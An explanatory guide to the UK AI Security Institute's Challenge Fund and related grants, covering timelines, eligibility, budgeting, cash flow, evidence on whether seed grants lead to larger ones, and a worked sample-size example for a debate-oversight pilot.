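# Using the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund grants to prepare for larger AI safety funding

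## What the Challenge Fund offered and which AISI grants are open now

The Challenge Fund was a 2025 UK government scheme that offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), ran it. Researchers are often advised to treat a grant of this size as a pilot, a short project whose results show a larger funder that a bigger one is feasible and worth paying for. The larger grant might come from the Alignment Project, an AISI-led fund that offered up to £1 million per project. It could also come from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which contains the UK's public research councils, or the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers and their teams for up to five years.

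The Challenge Fund closed on 1 August 2025. As of early December 2026, AISI appears to have no grant programme open to applications and has given no date for the next one. A researcher can still run a pilot with other funding and prepare for the next call, but any more specific guidance on AISI's terms can only be based on the rules of closed schemes.

### AISI and the fund's scope

The government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when its emphasis also changed. It evaluates the risks that advanced AI poses to national security and public safety, and works on ways to reduce them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of current AI governance, points out that ministers created the institute without legislation and that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from AI safety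 in general towards national security. AISI's priorities can therefore change between calls, and a proposal written for an old call may need substantive changes.

The government launched the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, a month after the renaming, with a budget of £5 million, according to the press release *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply. The budget was enough for 25 projects at the maximum award of £200,000, or 100 at the minimum of £50,000. By June, AISI had received more than a hundred applications, according to *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, so it could not have funded them all even at the minimum.

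Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* page lists the four priority areas: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards stop people from misusing an AI system, including people who actively try to get round them. Control means that humans can monitor an AI system acting on its own and step in when something goes wrong. Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. Societal resilience is the ability of systems such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids to withstand AI failures and misuse.

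AISI also took proposals outside the four areas if they bore on the safe and secure development of AI. Applicants had to show a clear route from the research to some practical effect, and the research had to be work "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", in the words of AISI's *Grants* page. A team that already had the money to run a pilot would therefore have struggled to explain why it needed the grant.

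### How fast was the process?

Small grants appeal partly because they should arrive quickly. AISI put "fast" in the name of a forerunner to the Challenge Fund, *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, which it announced in 2024. It planned to make about 20 exploratory or proof-of-concept awards and then invite bids for more substantial projects, the same sequence as the pilot plan.

When it launched the Challenge Fund, the UK government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. Counting from launch day, the deadline was 28 May 2025.

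AISI's original timetable for applicants was far slower. Applicants first sent in an expression of interest, a short form AISI used for shortlisting. Those shortlisted then wrote a full proposal with help from a Research Sponsor, an AISI researcher assigned to improve the proposal and follow the project. AISI allowed itself up to 12 weeks for the expression of interest alone, as long as the full period given in the press release. By about June 2025 it had cut the limits sharply, after applicants asked for a clearer and faster process.

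| Step | First timetable | Revised timetable, about June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI assesses the expression of interest | up to 12 weeks | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Applicant writes the full proposal | typically 4 to 6 weeks | typically 2 weeks |
| AISI decides on the full proposal | up to 12 weeks | up to 4 weeks |
| Total if AISI uses all its time | 28 to 30 weeks | 8 to 10 weeks |

Eight to ten weeks is quick for a research grant, but twenty-eight to thirty weeks is more than half a year, too long to call "fast". The times AISI set for its own decisions are maximums, so it may have decided sooner. It does not appear to have published how long its decisions took, so outsiders can't tell which timetable was closer to what applicants experienced.

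Both totals also leave out the time between the decision and the signing of the grant agreement, which the revised timetable doesn't limit. AISI promised a kick-off meeting within two weeks of signing, so a pilot's start date depended on how quickly AISI and the host organisation (the university or other body that employs the lead applicant and receives the money) could finish the paperwork.

### Could a pilot have fed into the Alignment Project?

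The dates made it close to impossible to follow a Challenge Fund pilot with an application to the Alignment Project, the obvious next step because AISI led both. The Alignment Project took applications only from 30 July to 10 September 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). It opened two days before the Challenge Fund closed.

If AISI took as long as its first timetable allowed, someone who applied to the Challenge Fund on 5 March, the first possible day, would have received an answer to their expression of interest on 28 May. They would have submitted the full proposal between 25 June and 9 July and received a final decision between 17 September and 1 October. The Alignment Project closed to new applicants at least a week before that decision, so they would have had to apply for the larger grant without pilot results and without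 knowing whether their pilot would be funded.

The plan still doesn't work under the revised timetable. A researcher who applied on 12 June, the day of AISI's second webinar for applicants, could expect a decision between 7 and 21 August. That left three to five weeks to sign an agreement, hold the kick-off meeting and do the research before the Alignment Project's deadline.

The only schedule that nearly works relies on the promise in the press release. It assumes that AISI made an award on 28 May and that the team began the same day, with the agreement signed and the staff in place. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly. A four-month pilot would have ended on 28 September, too late for the Alignment Project's expression of interest but about two weeks before full applications were due on 15 October. A very lucky team could therefore have included its results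 in the full application, if its expression of interest had succeeded without them.

AISI's guidance also encouraged unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants to apply to the Alignment Project, the larger fund. The two funds' award sizes overlapped. Alignment Project grants started at £50,000, so a researcher who wanted a pilot-sized sum for alignment work could have applied there.

A second Alignment Project round in the summer of 2026 would have come just in time for researchers finishing a Challenge Fund pilot. Under the revised timetable, someone who applied to the Challenge Fund on its last day could expect an answer by 10 October 2025 at the latest. With a month or two for contracts and six months for the research, the pilot would end in May or June 2026. For several months this seemed a sensible plan, because the government had said the round was coming.

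### What AISI has said since

On 20 February 2026 the government announced the Alignment Project's first awards, to 60 projects. Its press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, said a second round was "due to open this summer". In March the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* page still listed applications as reopening in summer 2026, and said people could email for updates.

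In April, AISI stated that none of its grant programmes was accepting applications, which did not rule out a summer opening. By August, the notice on its page for *The Alignment Project* now read "We are unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", but added that AISI expected to run further academic grant programmes. AISI gave no reason for the change. On 12 October 2026, its homepage listed no open call, and no newer notice seems to have replaced the August one since.

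| AISI programme | Applications | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | announced in 2024 | closed, with 20 projects selected |
| Challenge Fund | 5 March to 1 August 2025 | closed, no further round announced |
| Alignment Project | 30 July to 10 September 2025 | closed, similar programme "unlikely" in 2026 |

The August notice covers 2026, which ends in less than a month, and makes no commitment either way about 2027. The word "academic" also makes it unclear whether non-profits outside universities, which could apply to both the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project, will be eligible for future grants. A non-profit that is counting on AISI funding should probably ask before planning around the next call.

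The 2025 calendar gives some idea of how much warning to expect. Applicants to the Alignment Project had six weeks between the opening and the deadline, most of it in August. AISI planned to announce the shortlist by 18 September, which left under four weeks to finish the full proposal. If the next programme runs on a similar schedule, a pilot that starts when the call opens will not produce results in time for the application. That is the best argument for starting a pilot now with other funding, even with no AISI call announced, as long as the pilot is worth doing for its own sake.

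### Closing dates can move, and listings go stale

The Challenge Fund may have closed much earlier than its first applicants expected. In April 2025, the *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* listing on Stotles, a site that tracks public contracts, gave the closing date as "in a year". On 18 August 2025, a listing with the same title on Intelapp, a similar site, showed a deadline seven months away, or about March 2026. Both sites draw on government notices, so AISI most likely first advertised the fund as open for about a year and later brought the closing date forward.

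The official record doesn't settle this, because officials have edited the launch-day notice since it was published. That notice, on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's site for public contracts and some grants, now shows 1 August 2025. The new date was certainly public by 3 July, when DSIT published a second notice, Contracts Finder's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025). Anyone who relied on the previous date and missed the July notice lost the chance to apply. When a fund takes applications continuously, applicants therefore have little reason to wait for the advertised closing date.

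Intelapp's listing was also wrong in that August copy, which marked the fund "Open" more than two weeks after it had closed. Other sites stayed out of date for longer. In December 2025 Business Wales, a government-backed advice service for companies, still listed applications as open, and MyResearchConnect's *AISI Challenge Fund* entry left the closing date blank. Granted AI, a grant-search site, correctly listed the fund as closed in May 2026 but told readers to expect future rounds. AISI's published notices don't support that. The August statement about further academic grants came later and doesn't mention the Challenge Fund.

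These sites are fine for learning that a scheme exists. Readers can check whether it is open on AISI's grants page, which the August notice lists as the source of updates, and on Contracts Finder, which now labels both Challenge Fund notices "Closed opportunity". The date matters even on official pages, because the version of AISI's grants page that invites applicants to the June 2025 webinar describes the Challenge Fund in the future tense. A reader who finds an old copy through a search engine could easily mistake it for an open call.

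## Checking eligibility and budgeting a small AISI grant

The AI Security Institute (AISI) accepted Challenge Fund applications from universities and non-profits in any country. The detailed eligibility rules were in an application pack, which is hard to find now that the fund has closed. The best substitute is the set of documents AISI published for the Alignment Project in July and August 2025.

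AISI seems to have adapted those documents from the Challenge Fund's. Its first set of answers to Alignment Project applicants included a question about whether unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants could reuse their applications "for the Challenge Fund". AISI corrected the name two weeks later. The two funds' payment terms are also worded almost identically. The Alignment Project's rules are therefore good evidence of how AISI runs its grants, but they don't prove what the Challenge Fund required, and the next programme may have different rules.

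### Who could apply

The lead applicant had to work for an eligible organisation. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* defines an academic institution as one that can receive money from its own country's research funding agency, such as the UK research councils or the US National Science Foundation. A non-profit must be a registered legal entity that operates for public or social benefit, such as a UK charity.

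The lead applicant also needed an employment contract with the organisation for the whole grant period. Most of the difficult cases depend on this rule.

A lecturer with a permanent post met the contract requirement. A postdoc whose contract ended before the project did needed either an extension or a colleague with a longer contract to lead it. The grant could pay salaries, but AISI's published answers don't cover whether a postdoc could use it to fund the extension, so anyone in that position should ask first. EPSRC (2025), the UKRI council for engineering and physical sciences, is slightly stricter. It requires a fixed-term contract to run beyond the end of the project, and the university must give the researcher the same support as a permanent employee. An extension that only just meets AISI's requirement might therefore be too short for a later UKRI bid.

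PhD students could be collaborators on an Alignment Project grant, but they could be lead applicants only if the host employed them. If a shortlisted team had named a student without such employment as lead, AISI planned to ask the team to name an employed member instead. The grant could support a student's work on the project, but not a full four-year PhD.

The rules were less clear for researchers with no employer in the field. In answers published after its August 2025 webinar, the AI Security Institute (AISI) welcomed independent researchers and said it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the grant, but elsewhere in the same document it promised only to consider this case by case. AISI made no such offer on the Challenge Fund's page, so it is safer to find a host before applying. An independent researcher can also join someone else's project as a paid consultant.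 Career changers could apply too, but AISI warned that they were less likely to be approved without evidence that they had delivered work in the field.

All applicants, including non-profits, had to pass checks on their legal registration and financial viability. These checks are harder for a new organisation with few accounts to show, and AISI would not cover set-up costs. The Challenge Fund notice on Contracts Finder (2025) has "No" under suitability for voluntary, community and social enterprises, but this was probably a mistake, as AISI's own page explicitly invited non-profits.

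The Challenge Fund did not invite companies to apply. The Alignment Project accepted them because some of its other funders were willing to back them, possibly in return for equity.

### The £315,000 subsidy threshold

Under one Alignment Project rule, an applicant could be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 over the last three financial years, which may worry a university that receives millions of pounds in public grants. The limit comes from the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which regulates public money that could give one business an advantage over others. The Act lets public bodies give a business up to £315,000 in total over that period with fewer checks, as Minimal Financial Assistance.

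The limit applies only to an "enterprise", meaning an organisation that offers goods or services on a market. A university that does fundamental research without commercial sales isn't an enterprise, so its other grants don't count towards the limit. A research body that sells AI models might be an enterprise.

AISI told applicants that the limit "generally" does not apply to non-profits, but it may apply to one that sells safety evaluations to AI companies, even if it is a charity, because the test is what the organisation does. Such a non-profit should add up any past awards made as Minimal Financial Assistance. The new grant would normally count towards the total, so an organisation that had already received £200,000 could not take another £160,000 by this route.

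It would also need to keep the funded research apart from its commercial work. DSIT's *The Alignment Project Grant Funding Agreement*, an example contract for projects the department funded itself, requires the research to be non-commercial. The host must ensure the grant doesn't subsidise its other activities.

### What to settle with the research office before applying

AISI told applicants that the agreement was typically not negotiable, and gave successful ones two weeks to sign and return it. A university's research office should therefore read the terms before the application goes in. The published example still contains an official's comment asking a colleague whether one clause needs changing, so the final version may differ. The Alignment Project's other funders could also use their own contracts.

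**Authority to apply.** The lead applicant had to confirm they had authority to begin the application for the organisation. AISI accepted expressions of interest from people who did not yet have every approval they needed, but it advised them to contact their research and finance offices early. An authorised signatory must sign the agreement, with evidence of their authority.

**Recruitment and ethics approval.** Hiring can take up much of a short project. AISI let applicants include recruitment time in their timetable or request a later start. It also asked them to declare any ethics approval they needed, so it could decide whether to start funding before approval was granted. However, under the example agreement, DSIT can suspend or end the grant if work hasn't started within three months of the beginning of the funding period. DSIT also won't pay for commitments the host made before that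 period unless it has agreed to them in writing. The research office should choose a start date that leaves time to hire, and avoid spending money early expecting to claim it back.

**Ownership and licensing.** The host owns the results, and the government receives a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use them and to let others use them. The example agreement is broader than AISI's short summary suggests. It allows the sale of products that incorporate the material, and defines the material as everything the host produces during the funding period. Read literally, that could include unrelated work by other departments. DSIT probably didn't intend this, but a research office should ask for written confirmation, especially if the project will use a partner's code or data.

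**Publication.** AISI said it would decide on any publication restrictions case by case, and that applicants should check before releasing results. The example agreement has no general requirement for DSIT to approve papers. It protects the department's confidential information, requires grantees to acknowledge DSIT's support, and treats publishing costs as eligible. A team that needs a public paper or dataset for its next application should still confirm any restrictions before signing.

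**Changing university.** AISI said it would terminate the agreement if the applicant moved to another university. The example agreement does not end automatically in that case, but either side can end it for any reason with 30 working days' notice. The host can also transfer the grant to another organisation with DSIT's approval. That could allow a move, but AISI's answer suggests that applicants should not rely on it. An applicant who expects to change jobs should wait and apply from the new university, or let a colleague lead.

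The notice clause also affects staff. If DSIT ends the grant early, it won't pay the cost of ending or transferring anyone's employment, so a university that has hired a postdoc for eight months could have to pay the remaining salary itself.

The host can't change the funded work without a signed variation, and DSIT can demand repayment if it considers progress unsatisfactory. The measures of progress are part of the agreement, so the team should define them by work completed, such as experiments run and datasets released. A pilot's outcome is uncertain, and if a target required the method to succeed, DSIT could demand repayment even when the pilot produced a useful negative result.

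### Which costs were eligible?

The Challenge Fund had its own cost guidance from about June 2025. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, a later AI Security Institute document, also covers small grants and assumes that projects last four to six months.

| Category | What the Alignment Project paid for | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | salaries, employer's tax and pension contributions, contractors | only time spent on the project, with records to prove it |
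| Materials and minor equipment | supplies and hardware | mainly for the project; deduct any resale value |
| Licences and access | software, datasets, cloud computing | essential to the research and in proportion to its length |
| Travel | transport, accommodation, meals | receipts needed; no ordinary commuting |
| Overheads | rent, administration, shared IT | the host organisation's only |

AISI covered all eligible costs up to the agreed maximum. It would not pay for contingency, training, long-term capital purchases, gifts or lobbying. Without a contingency line, a team had to price each item realistically at the start, because the host paid for any overrun unless AISI agreed to provide more. Computing is often the hardest cost to predict. The Challenge Fund could sometimes provide computing resources as well as money, so it was worth asking about them before budgeting for cloud services.

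Overheads could be zero, 20% of labour costs, or a figure the host calculated itself. AISI processed the 20% option faster because it needed no further documents, while it reviewed calculated figures after a successful application. An invented £160,000 budget shows what the choice can cost:

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Staff | £110,000 |
| Overheads at 20% of staff costs | £22,000 |
| Computing and licences | £20,000 |
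| Travel | £5,000 |
| Minor equipment | £3,000 |
| **Total** | **£160,000** |

If the host's real overheads are 50% of staff costs, they come to £55,000, and the 20% option leaves it £33,000 short. A research office may therefore insist on its own calculation, which leaves less for research within the same total. UKRI's rules also differ, so the team can't simply scale this budget up for a larger bid there.

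A team following the pilot plan may be able to use the grant to pay for time spent writing its next application. The cost guidance and the agreement both rule out using the money "to petition for additional funding". But the agreement lists "developing proposals for future research grants" as an eligible cost if DSIT's grant manager considers the award a government research grant. The distinction is probably between preparing a research proposal and lobbying for money. A team that wants to charge proposal-writing time should get the grant manager's agreement in writing.

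The host can apply for the next grant, but the agreement forbids applying for a second grant for work that DSIT has already paid for in full. If another funder might share the cost of the pilot, the host must tell DSIT, which can refuse to let the host accept the money.

### Paying first and claiming later

The Challenge Fund originally paid successful applicants only when the project was complete. Around June 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) changed this to monthly payments in arrears, partly to help smaller organisations with cash flow. The host still had to spend the money before claiming it, though AISI would consider one advance payment in exceptional circumstances. The Alignment Project used the same terms.

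Under the example agreement, the host claims by the tenth working day of the next month, about two weeks after the month ends. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim, but the agreement sets no deadline for approval. A host that claims immediately and gets quick approval might be paid 30 days after the month ends. One that takes the full two weeks would wait about 44 days plus the approval time, so 60 days is a reasonable cautious assumption.

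Suppose the £160,000 project lasts eight months and costs £20,000 a month. The table shows how much of its own money the host has spent at the end of each month, before any payment due that day arrives.

| End of month | Paid 30 days after each month | Paid 60 days after each month | Paid on completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| 2 | £40,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
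| 3 | £40,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| 6 | £40,000 | £60,000 | £120,000 |
| 8 | £40,000 | £60,000 | £160,000 |
| 9 | £20,000 | £40,000 | £160,000 |

With monthly claims, the host must cover a peak of £40,000 to £60,000 while it waits for reimbursement. Under the original terms, it would have had to cover the whole £160,000 and wait for the final payment. Each further month of delay adds £20,000, and DSIT may refuse a claim that is late or incomplete. Spending the same budget over six months would raise the peak to about £53,000 to £80,000.

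A university can usually absorb this, but a small non-profit may be unable to use the grant because of it. A non-profit that spends £25,000 a month on its other work and has three months of reserves (£75,000) would have £15,000 left at the £60,000 peak, enough for about 18 days of other spending. If the grant were paid only on completion, the non-profit would be £85,000 short.

The host could borrow to fill the gap, but it would need DSIT's written consent, and loan interest isn't an eligible cost. It would be better to ask for an advance before signing, since AISI would have to write it into the agreement. A £40,000 advance would reduce the £60,000 peak to £20,000 if DSIT recovered it only from the last claims. Spreading the work over 12 months instead would reduce the peak to £40,000, but the team would have to justify the longer project.

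The non-profit could also ask a university to host the grant, with the non-profit as a collaborator. The university would then deal with DSIT and could pay the non-profit sooner, if their contract required it. But a university employee would have to be the lead applicant, and the non-profit could not claim its own overheads.

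## Choosing and designing a pilot project

The pilot plan assumes that winning a small grant makes a larger one more likely. People who win a first grant tend to win more later, but funders chose them because they looked promising, so many would have done well anyway. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program*, an evaluation of a US scheme for early-career medical researchers, found that 72% of award winners later received funding from the National Institutes of Health, against 58% of unsuccessful applicants. The gap could come from the award or from good selection.

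Better studies compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups have almost the same scores, so who got funded is mostly luck, and later differences between them are probably due to the grant.

### Do small grants lead to larger ones?

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) makes this comparison for a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. Of the applicants ranked one or two places above the funding line, 26% later won the same programme's mid-career grant, worth up to €800,000, compared with 10% of those one or two places below it. After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more from Dutch and European grants, not counting the first award.

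Some of this gap exists because only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Among those who applied, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won, closing roughly 5 of the gap's 16 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the people who chose to apply may differ between the two groups.

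Newer evidence points to a much smaller effect. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) repeated the comparison with more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries (*Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*). Near the funding line, 20% of winners and 18% of losers won a later grant. The study followed each applicant within only one funder, so it can't show whether a grant from AISI would help someone win one from UKRI.

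Losing applicants may also find money elsewhere. *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) studied people who applied to the European Research Council (ERC) between 2007 and 2013. Applicants who narrowly won later received more EU funding than those who narrowly lost, but they didn't have more sources of funding overall, and the grant had no clear effect on their publications. ERC grants are far larger than a pilot's budget, so this is weak evidence about seed grants (small awards that pay for early work in the hope that larger funding follows).

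The closest evidence on pilot grants comes from studies of companies. The US Department of Energy gives small firms about $150,000 for nine months of proof-of-concept work. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that this grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports an increase from 10% to 19%. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) found that each previous award a firm had won reduced the grant's effect on patents by 20%.

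A similar European scheme had no such success with its small grants. *The causal effects of R&D grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2020) found that €50,000 for a feasibility study generally had no significant effect on the firms that won it, while grants of up to €2.5 million had large effects. The 2022 version of the paper suggests that the small grants failed because they were too small and the work was too far from a marketable product. The EU has since dropped the small grants.

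### Why a first grant might help

A first grant could lead to larger grants later because it pays for better results, because later reviewers take it as a sign of quality, or because winners apply for more grants. The best pilot depends on which of these matters most.

For companies, the results of grant-funded work seem to matter when raising more money. Howell found that the officials' rankings didn't predict which firms would succeed, so investors had little reason to treat an award as a sign of quality. The money probably helped because firms used it to show that their technology worked. Oscilla Power, a wave-energy company, won a grant in May 2011 for engineering and prototype tests and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive said the proof-of-concept work had helped.

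The European scheme offers a more direct test, because it gave a "Seal of Excellence" to firms that deserved a grant but missed out when the budget ran short. Santoleri and colleagues found that these firms did no better than other unsuccessful applicants, so the seal made no difference without the money.

With academic grants, by contrast, better results can't easily explain the Dutch winners' later success, because they didn't publish more or gain more citations than the narrow losers. Bol and colleagues think the earlier award may have impressed reviewers, but also note that the grant may have given winners time to write a better proposal. In the larger study, RoRI found that the advantage came mostly from winners applying more often, and that reviewers did not favour them.

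None of these studies covers AI safety. A pilot in the field resembles the energy firms' work, since both test whether something is feasible, but a research council's panel may care less about a working prototype than a venture capitalist would. The finding about applications probably applies best to AI safety, so someone who narrowly misses a seed grant should still apply for the larger one.

### What happened to AISI's own grantees?

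The most useful evidence would be a list of Challenge Fund recipients and the funding they won next, but AISI does not seem to have published one. Contracts Finder lists the fund as a "Closed opportunity", a status that also covers schemes still considering applications, so it doesn't show whether AISI made awards. The best places to look for names are the government grants register and the acknowledgements in papers. Even a full list would be limited evidence for now, because the last pilots would have finished only around the middle of 2026, leaving very little time to apply for a larger grant and hear back.

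AISI has published more about the Challenge Fund's forerunner, the Systemic AI Safety Grants. Its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports over 300 applications. More than 150 external reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20 for seed grants of up to £200,000. Even for these small grants, only about one in 15 applications succeeded.

The projects ranged from certifying the safety of AI agents that operate computers to training workers who use autonomous vessels. AISI had planned to invite bids for larger projects afterwards, but its announcement of the awards covers only the next 12 months of work and doesn't mention those bids. Applicants to a future seed scheme should ask whether the follow-on stage has a budget and a date.

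AISI named the 20 teams, so anyone can look up which grants they have won since. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because several of the team leads were already well-known professors who could expect to win grants anyway.

Evidence from the wider literature on seed grants is also limited. In *A scoping review on the use of Research Development Awards*, Blatch-Jones and colleagues (2026) reviewed 102 articles and found fragmented evidence and few formal evaluations. They also found that lasting impact often depended on follow-on funding. A pilot could plausibly lead to a larger grant, but the evidence for this is weak, so the pilot should be useful even if no larger grant follows.

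### A worked example: does debate help non-experts?

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person chooses one. Suppose a team wants to know whether debate helps non-experts answer correctly.

The team writes questions, each with two possible answers, about long documents that the judges can't see. It randomly assigns the judges to two groups. In the comparison group, one AI system that has read the document argues for an answer, which is wrong half the time. In the debate group, two such systems argue for opposite answers. Judges in both groups then choose an answer.

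Say the pilot collects 100 judgements per arm, and judges are right 70% of the time with one adviser and 76% with a debate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends this far on either side of 6 points:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 100) ≈ 0.123, or about 12 points

The data are therefore compatible with debate making judges anywhere from 6 points worse to 18 points better, so the pilot can't establish that debate helps. If the true effect were 6 points, a pilot this size would reach statistical significance only about 16% of the time.

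The number of judgements each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.06² ≈ 855

The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection (power). The full study needs about 1,710 judgements in total, more than eight times as many as the pilot.

These judgements must also be independent. If each person makes ten, a good judge tends to get many of them right, so ten judgements from one person carry less information than one each from ten people. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is how strongly one person's judgements correlate. With ten judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the study needs about 1,240 judgements per arm. Reusing a few questions many times causes a similar problem.

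### Why the pilot's result shouldn't set the size of the next study

The pilot's estimate of the effect is so noisy that using it to calculate the size of the next study often goes wrong. If the true effect is 6 points, about one pilot in six will show 12 points or more. A team that believed the 12 points would plan for only 195 judgements per arm, which would give it a 27% chance of detecting the real effect. About another one in six will show no benefit or a negative effect, and the team might then drop a method that works.

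The team should decide the smallest difference that would matter and calculate the sample size from that. These figures assume 70% accuracy in the comparison arm and independent judgements.

| Smallest difference worth detecting | Judgements needed per arm |
| --- | --- |
| 5 points | about 1,250 |
| 6 points | about 855 |
| 10 points | about 290 |

Cost may then determine whether the team needs a pilot grant. If each judgement costs £6, the full study's 1,710 judgements would cost about £10,300, which fits easily within a £160,000 budget like the one in the previous section. The team could test its materials on a few people and go straight to the full study. If judges need training and each judgement costs £60, the total is about £103,000, and the case for a small pilot followed by a larger grant is much stronger.

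Some questions suit a small project better than others. To show that a safeguard can fail, a team needs only one working attack that others can reproduce. Automated tests can also produce thousands of results cheaply. Comparisons that depend on human judgement usually need large samples, so a pilot for one should test whether the full study is practical.

### What the pilot can deliver

By the end of the pilot, the team in the example should have questions and instructions that judges understand, and code that runs the debates and records the answers. It should also know how much a usable judgement costs and what share of judgements are unusable. If 15% are unusable, the full study must collect about 1,006 per arm to end up with 855. A reviewer can check figures like these, and they make the larger budget much easier to believe.

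Before it collects any data, the team should decide what would make it stop. The thresholds below are made up, and none depends on whether debate seemed to help.

| Measure | Continue | Fix and test again | Stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per usable judgement | under £40 | £40 to £70 | over £70 |
| Unusable judgements | under 15% | 15% to 30% | over 30% |
| Accuracy with one adviser | 60% to 80% | outside that range | still outside it after new questions |

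The accuracy limits are there because debate can't help much if judges are already right 95% of the time, and accuracy near 50% suggests they are guessing. A hundred judgements are enough to estimate accuracy to within about 9 points, which is enough to spot questions that are far too easy.

A preprint (a paper released before peer review) and public code let reviewers see the work before the larger application goes in. The preprint should give the whole interval, from −6 to +18 points, and shouldn't claim that debate works, because reviewers who know statistics will notice that the interval doesn't support that claim. The code should make it easy to swap in a newer AI model, as the ones in the pilot will probably be out of date when the larger project starts.

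### Small grants while AISI's are closed

Two funds that could have paid for a pilot like this closed to applications this autumn. SALIENT, a UKRI-funded research hub on national security and resilience, runs its own calls for short projects and gives the terms on its *Devolved Funding Calls* page. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, funds work on AI safety and AI-driven science through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call.

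| Fund | Size | Who can lead | Last deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALIENT, third call | £127,000 per project | UK universities | 2 October 2026 |
| Foresight Institute | typically $30,000 to $100,000 | individuals, teams and organisations | 31 October 2026 |

SALIENT expects to fund 50 to 70 projects over five years, so more calls are likely, and unsuccessful teams can apply again. Charities can join a university's project but can't lead it. The hub pays 80% of the full economic cost, a measure UK universities use that includes staff time, buildings and overheads. If the £127,000 is the full cost, SALIENT would pay £101,600 and the university would have to cover the other £25,400. SALIENT doesn't give follow-on funding to projects it already supports, so the larger grant would have to come from elsewhere.

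Foresight's call suits independent researchers better, but Foresight strongly favours people who will work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin hub. It also wants projects that use AI as their main tool. Reviews take about three months, so people who apply in October should hear back around the end of January 2027.

A university researcher who needs money sooner than that could start with their own research office. Blatch-Jones and colleagues count UKRI's Impact Acceleration Accounts among the UK's seed funding schemes. Each university manages its own account, so rules and deadlines vary. The researcher could also check for new calls from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of high-risk research.

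Applicants to small UKRI-funded calls should ask how the organisers will screen proposals. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a cybersecurity network, had used AI to reject half the applications before any person read them. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE agreed to redo the review after academics protested.

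## Applying to the Alignment Project, UKRI and the ERC

Of the three larger funders in the pilot plan, only UKRI takes AI safety proposals all year. The Alignment Project is closed, and the ERC normally runs one call a year for each of its main grants. The Alignment Project's rules are still worth knowing, because AISI may reuse many of them.

### How the Alignment Project chose projects

In the first stage, applicants confirmed they were eligible and wrote an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget, according to guidance from the AI Security Institute. Research Sponsors then judged the expression of interest against five criteria.

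Shortlisted applicants had three to four weeks to improve their proposals with a Research Sponsor, then submitted a full version with a detailed budget. The sponsor took no part in the final assessment. An independent panel reviewed the full applications and a selection board made the decisions, though other funders in the coalition could also apply their own criteria. AISI planned to answer applicants 8 to 10 weeks after the first deadline.

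An application had to pass all five criteria, so a very feasible project could still fail for lack of originality. The last column of the table below shows what the debate pilot from the previous section could contribute.

| Criterion | What applicants had to show | What the debate pilot could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | a well-defined problem that fits the fund's aims | little |
| Feasibility | clear methods, a realistic timeline and budget, plans for risks | tested materials, the cost per judgement, the share of unusable judgements |
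| Innovation | an original approach that goes beyond incremental improvement | little |
| Actionability | tangible outputs and a route to practical use | public code that other people can run |
| Capacity | a team with the expertise and track record to deliver, and a justified budget | a finished project and a preprint |

The innovation criterion is a problem for the pilot plan. If the team proposes the same experiment with eight times as many judgements, reviewers could easily see it as incremental. The team would also need a new question, such as whether debate still helps when one AI system is much more capable than the other.

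Applicants listed the five most relevant research outputs by themselves and any collaborators, which could include preprints and products as well as publications and patents. A preprint from a pilot could be one of the five. It would make little difference to a professor with many relevant papers, but it might be a newcomer's only relevant output. The form had no separate field for preliminary results, so applicants had to put them in the problem statement or the space for additional information.

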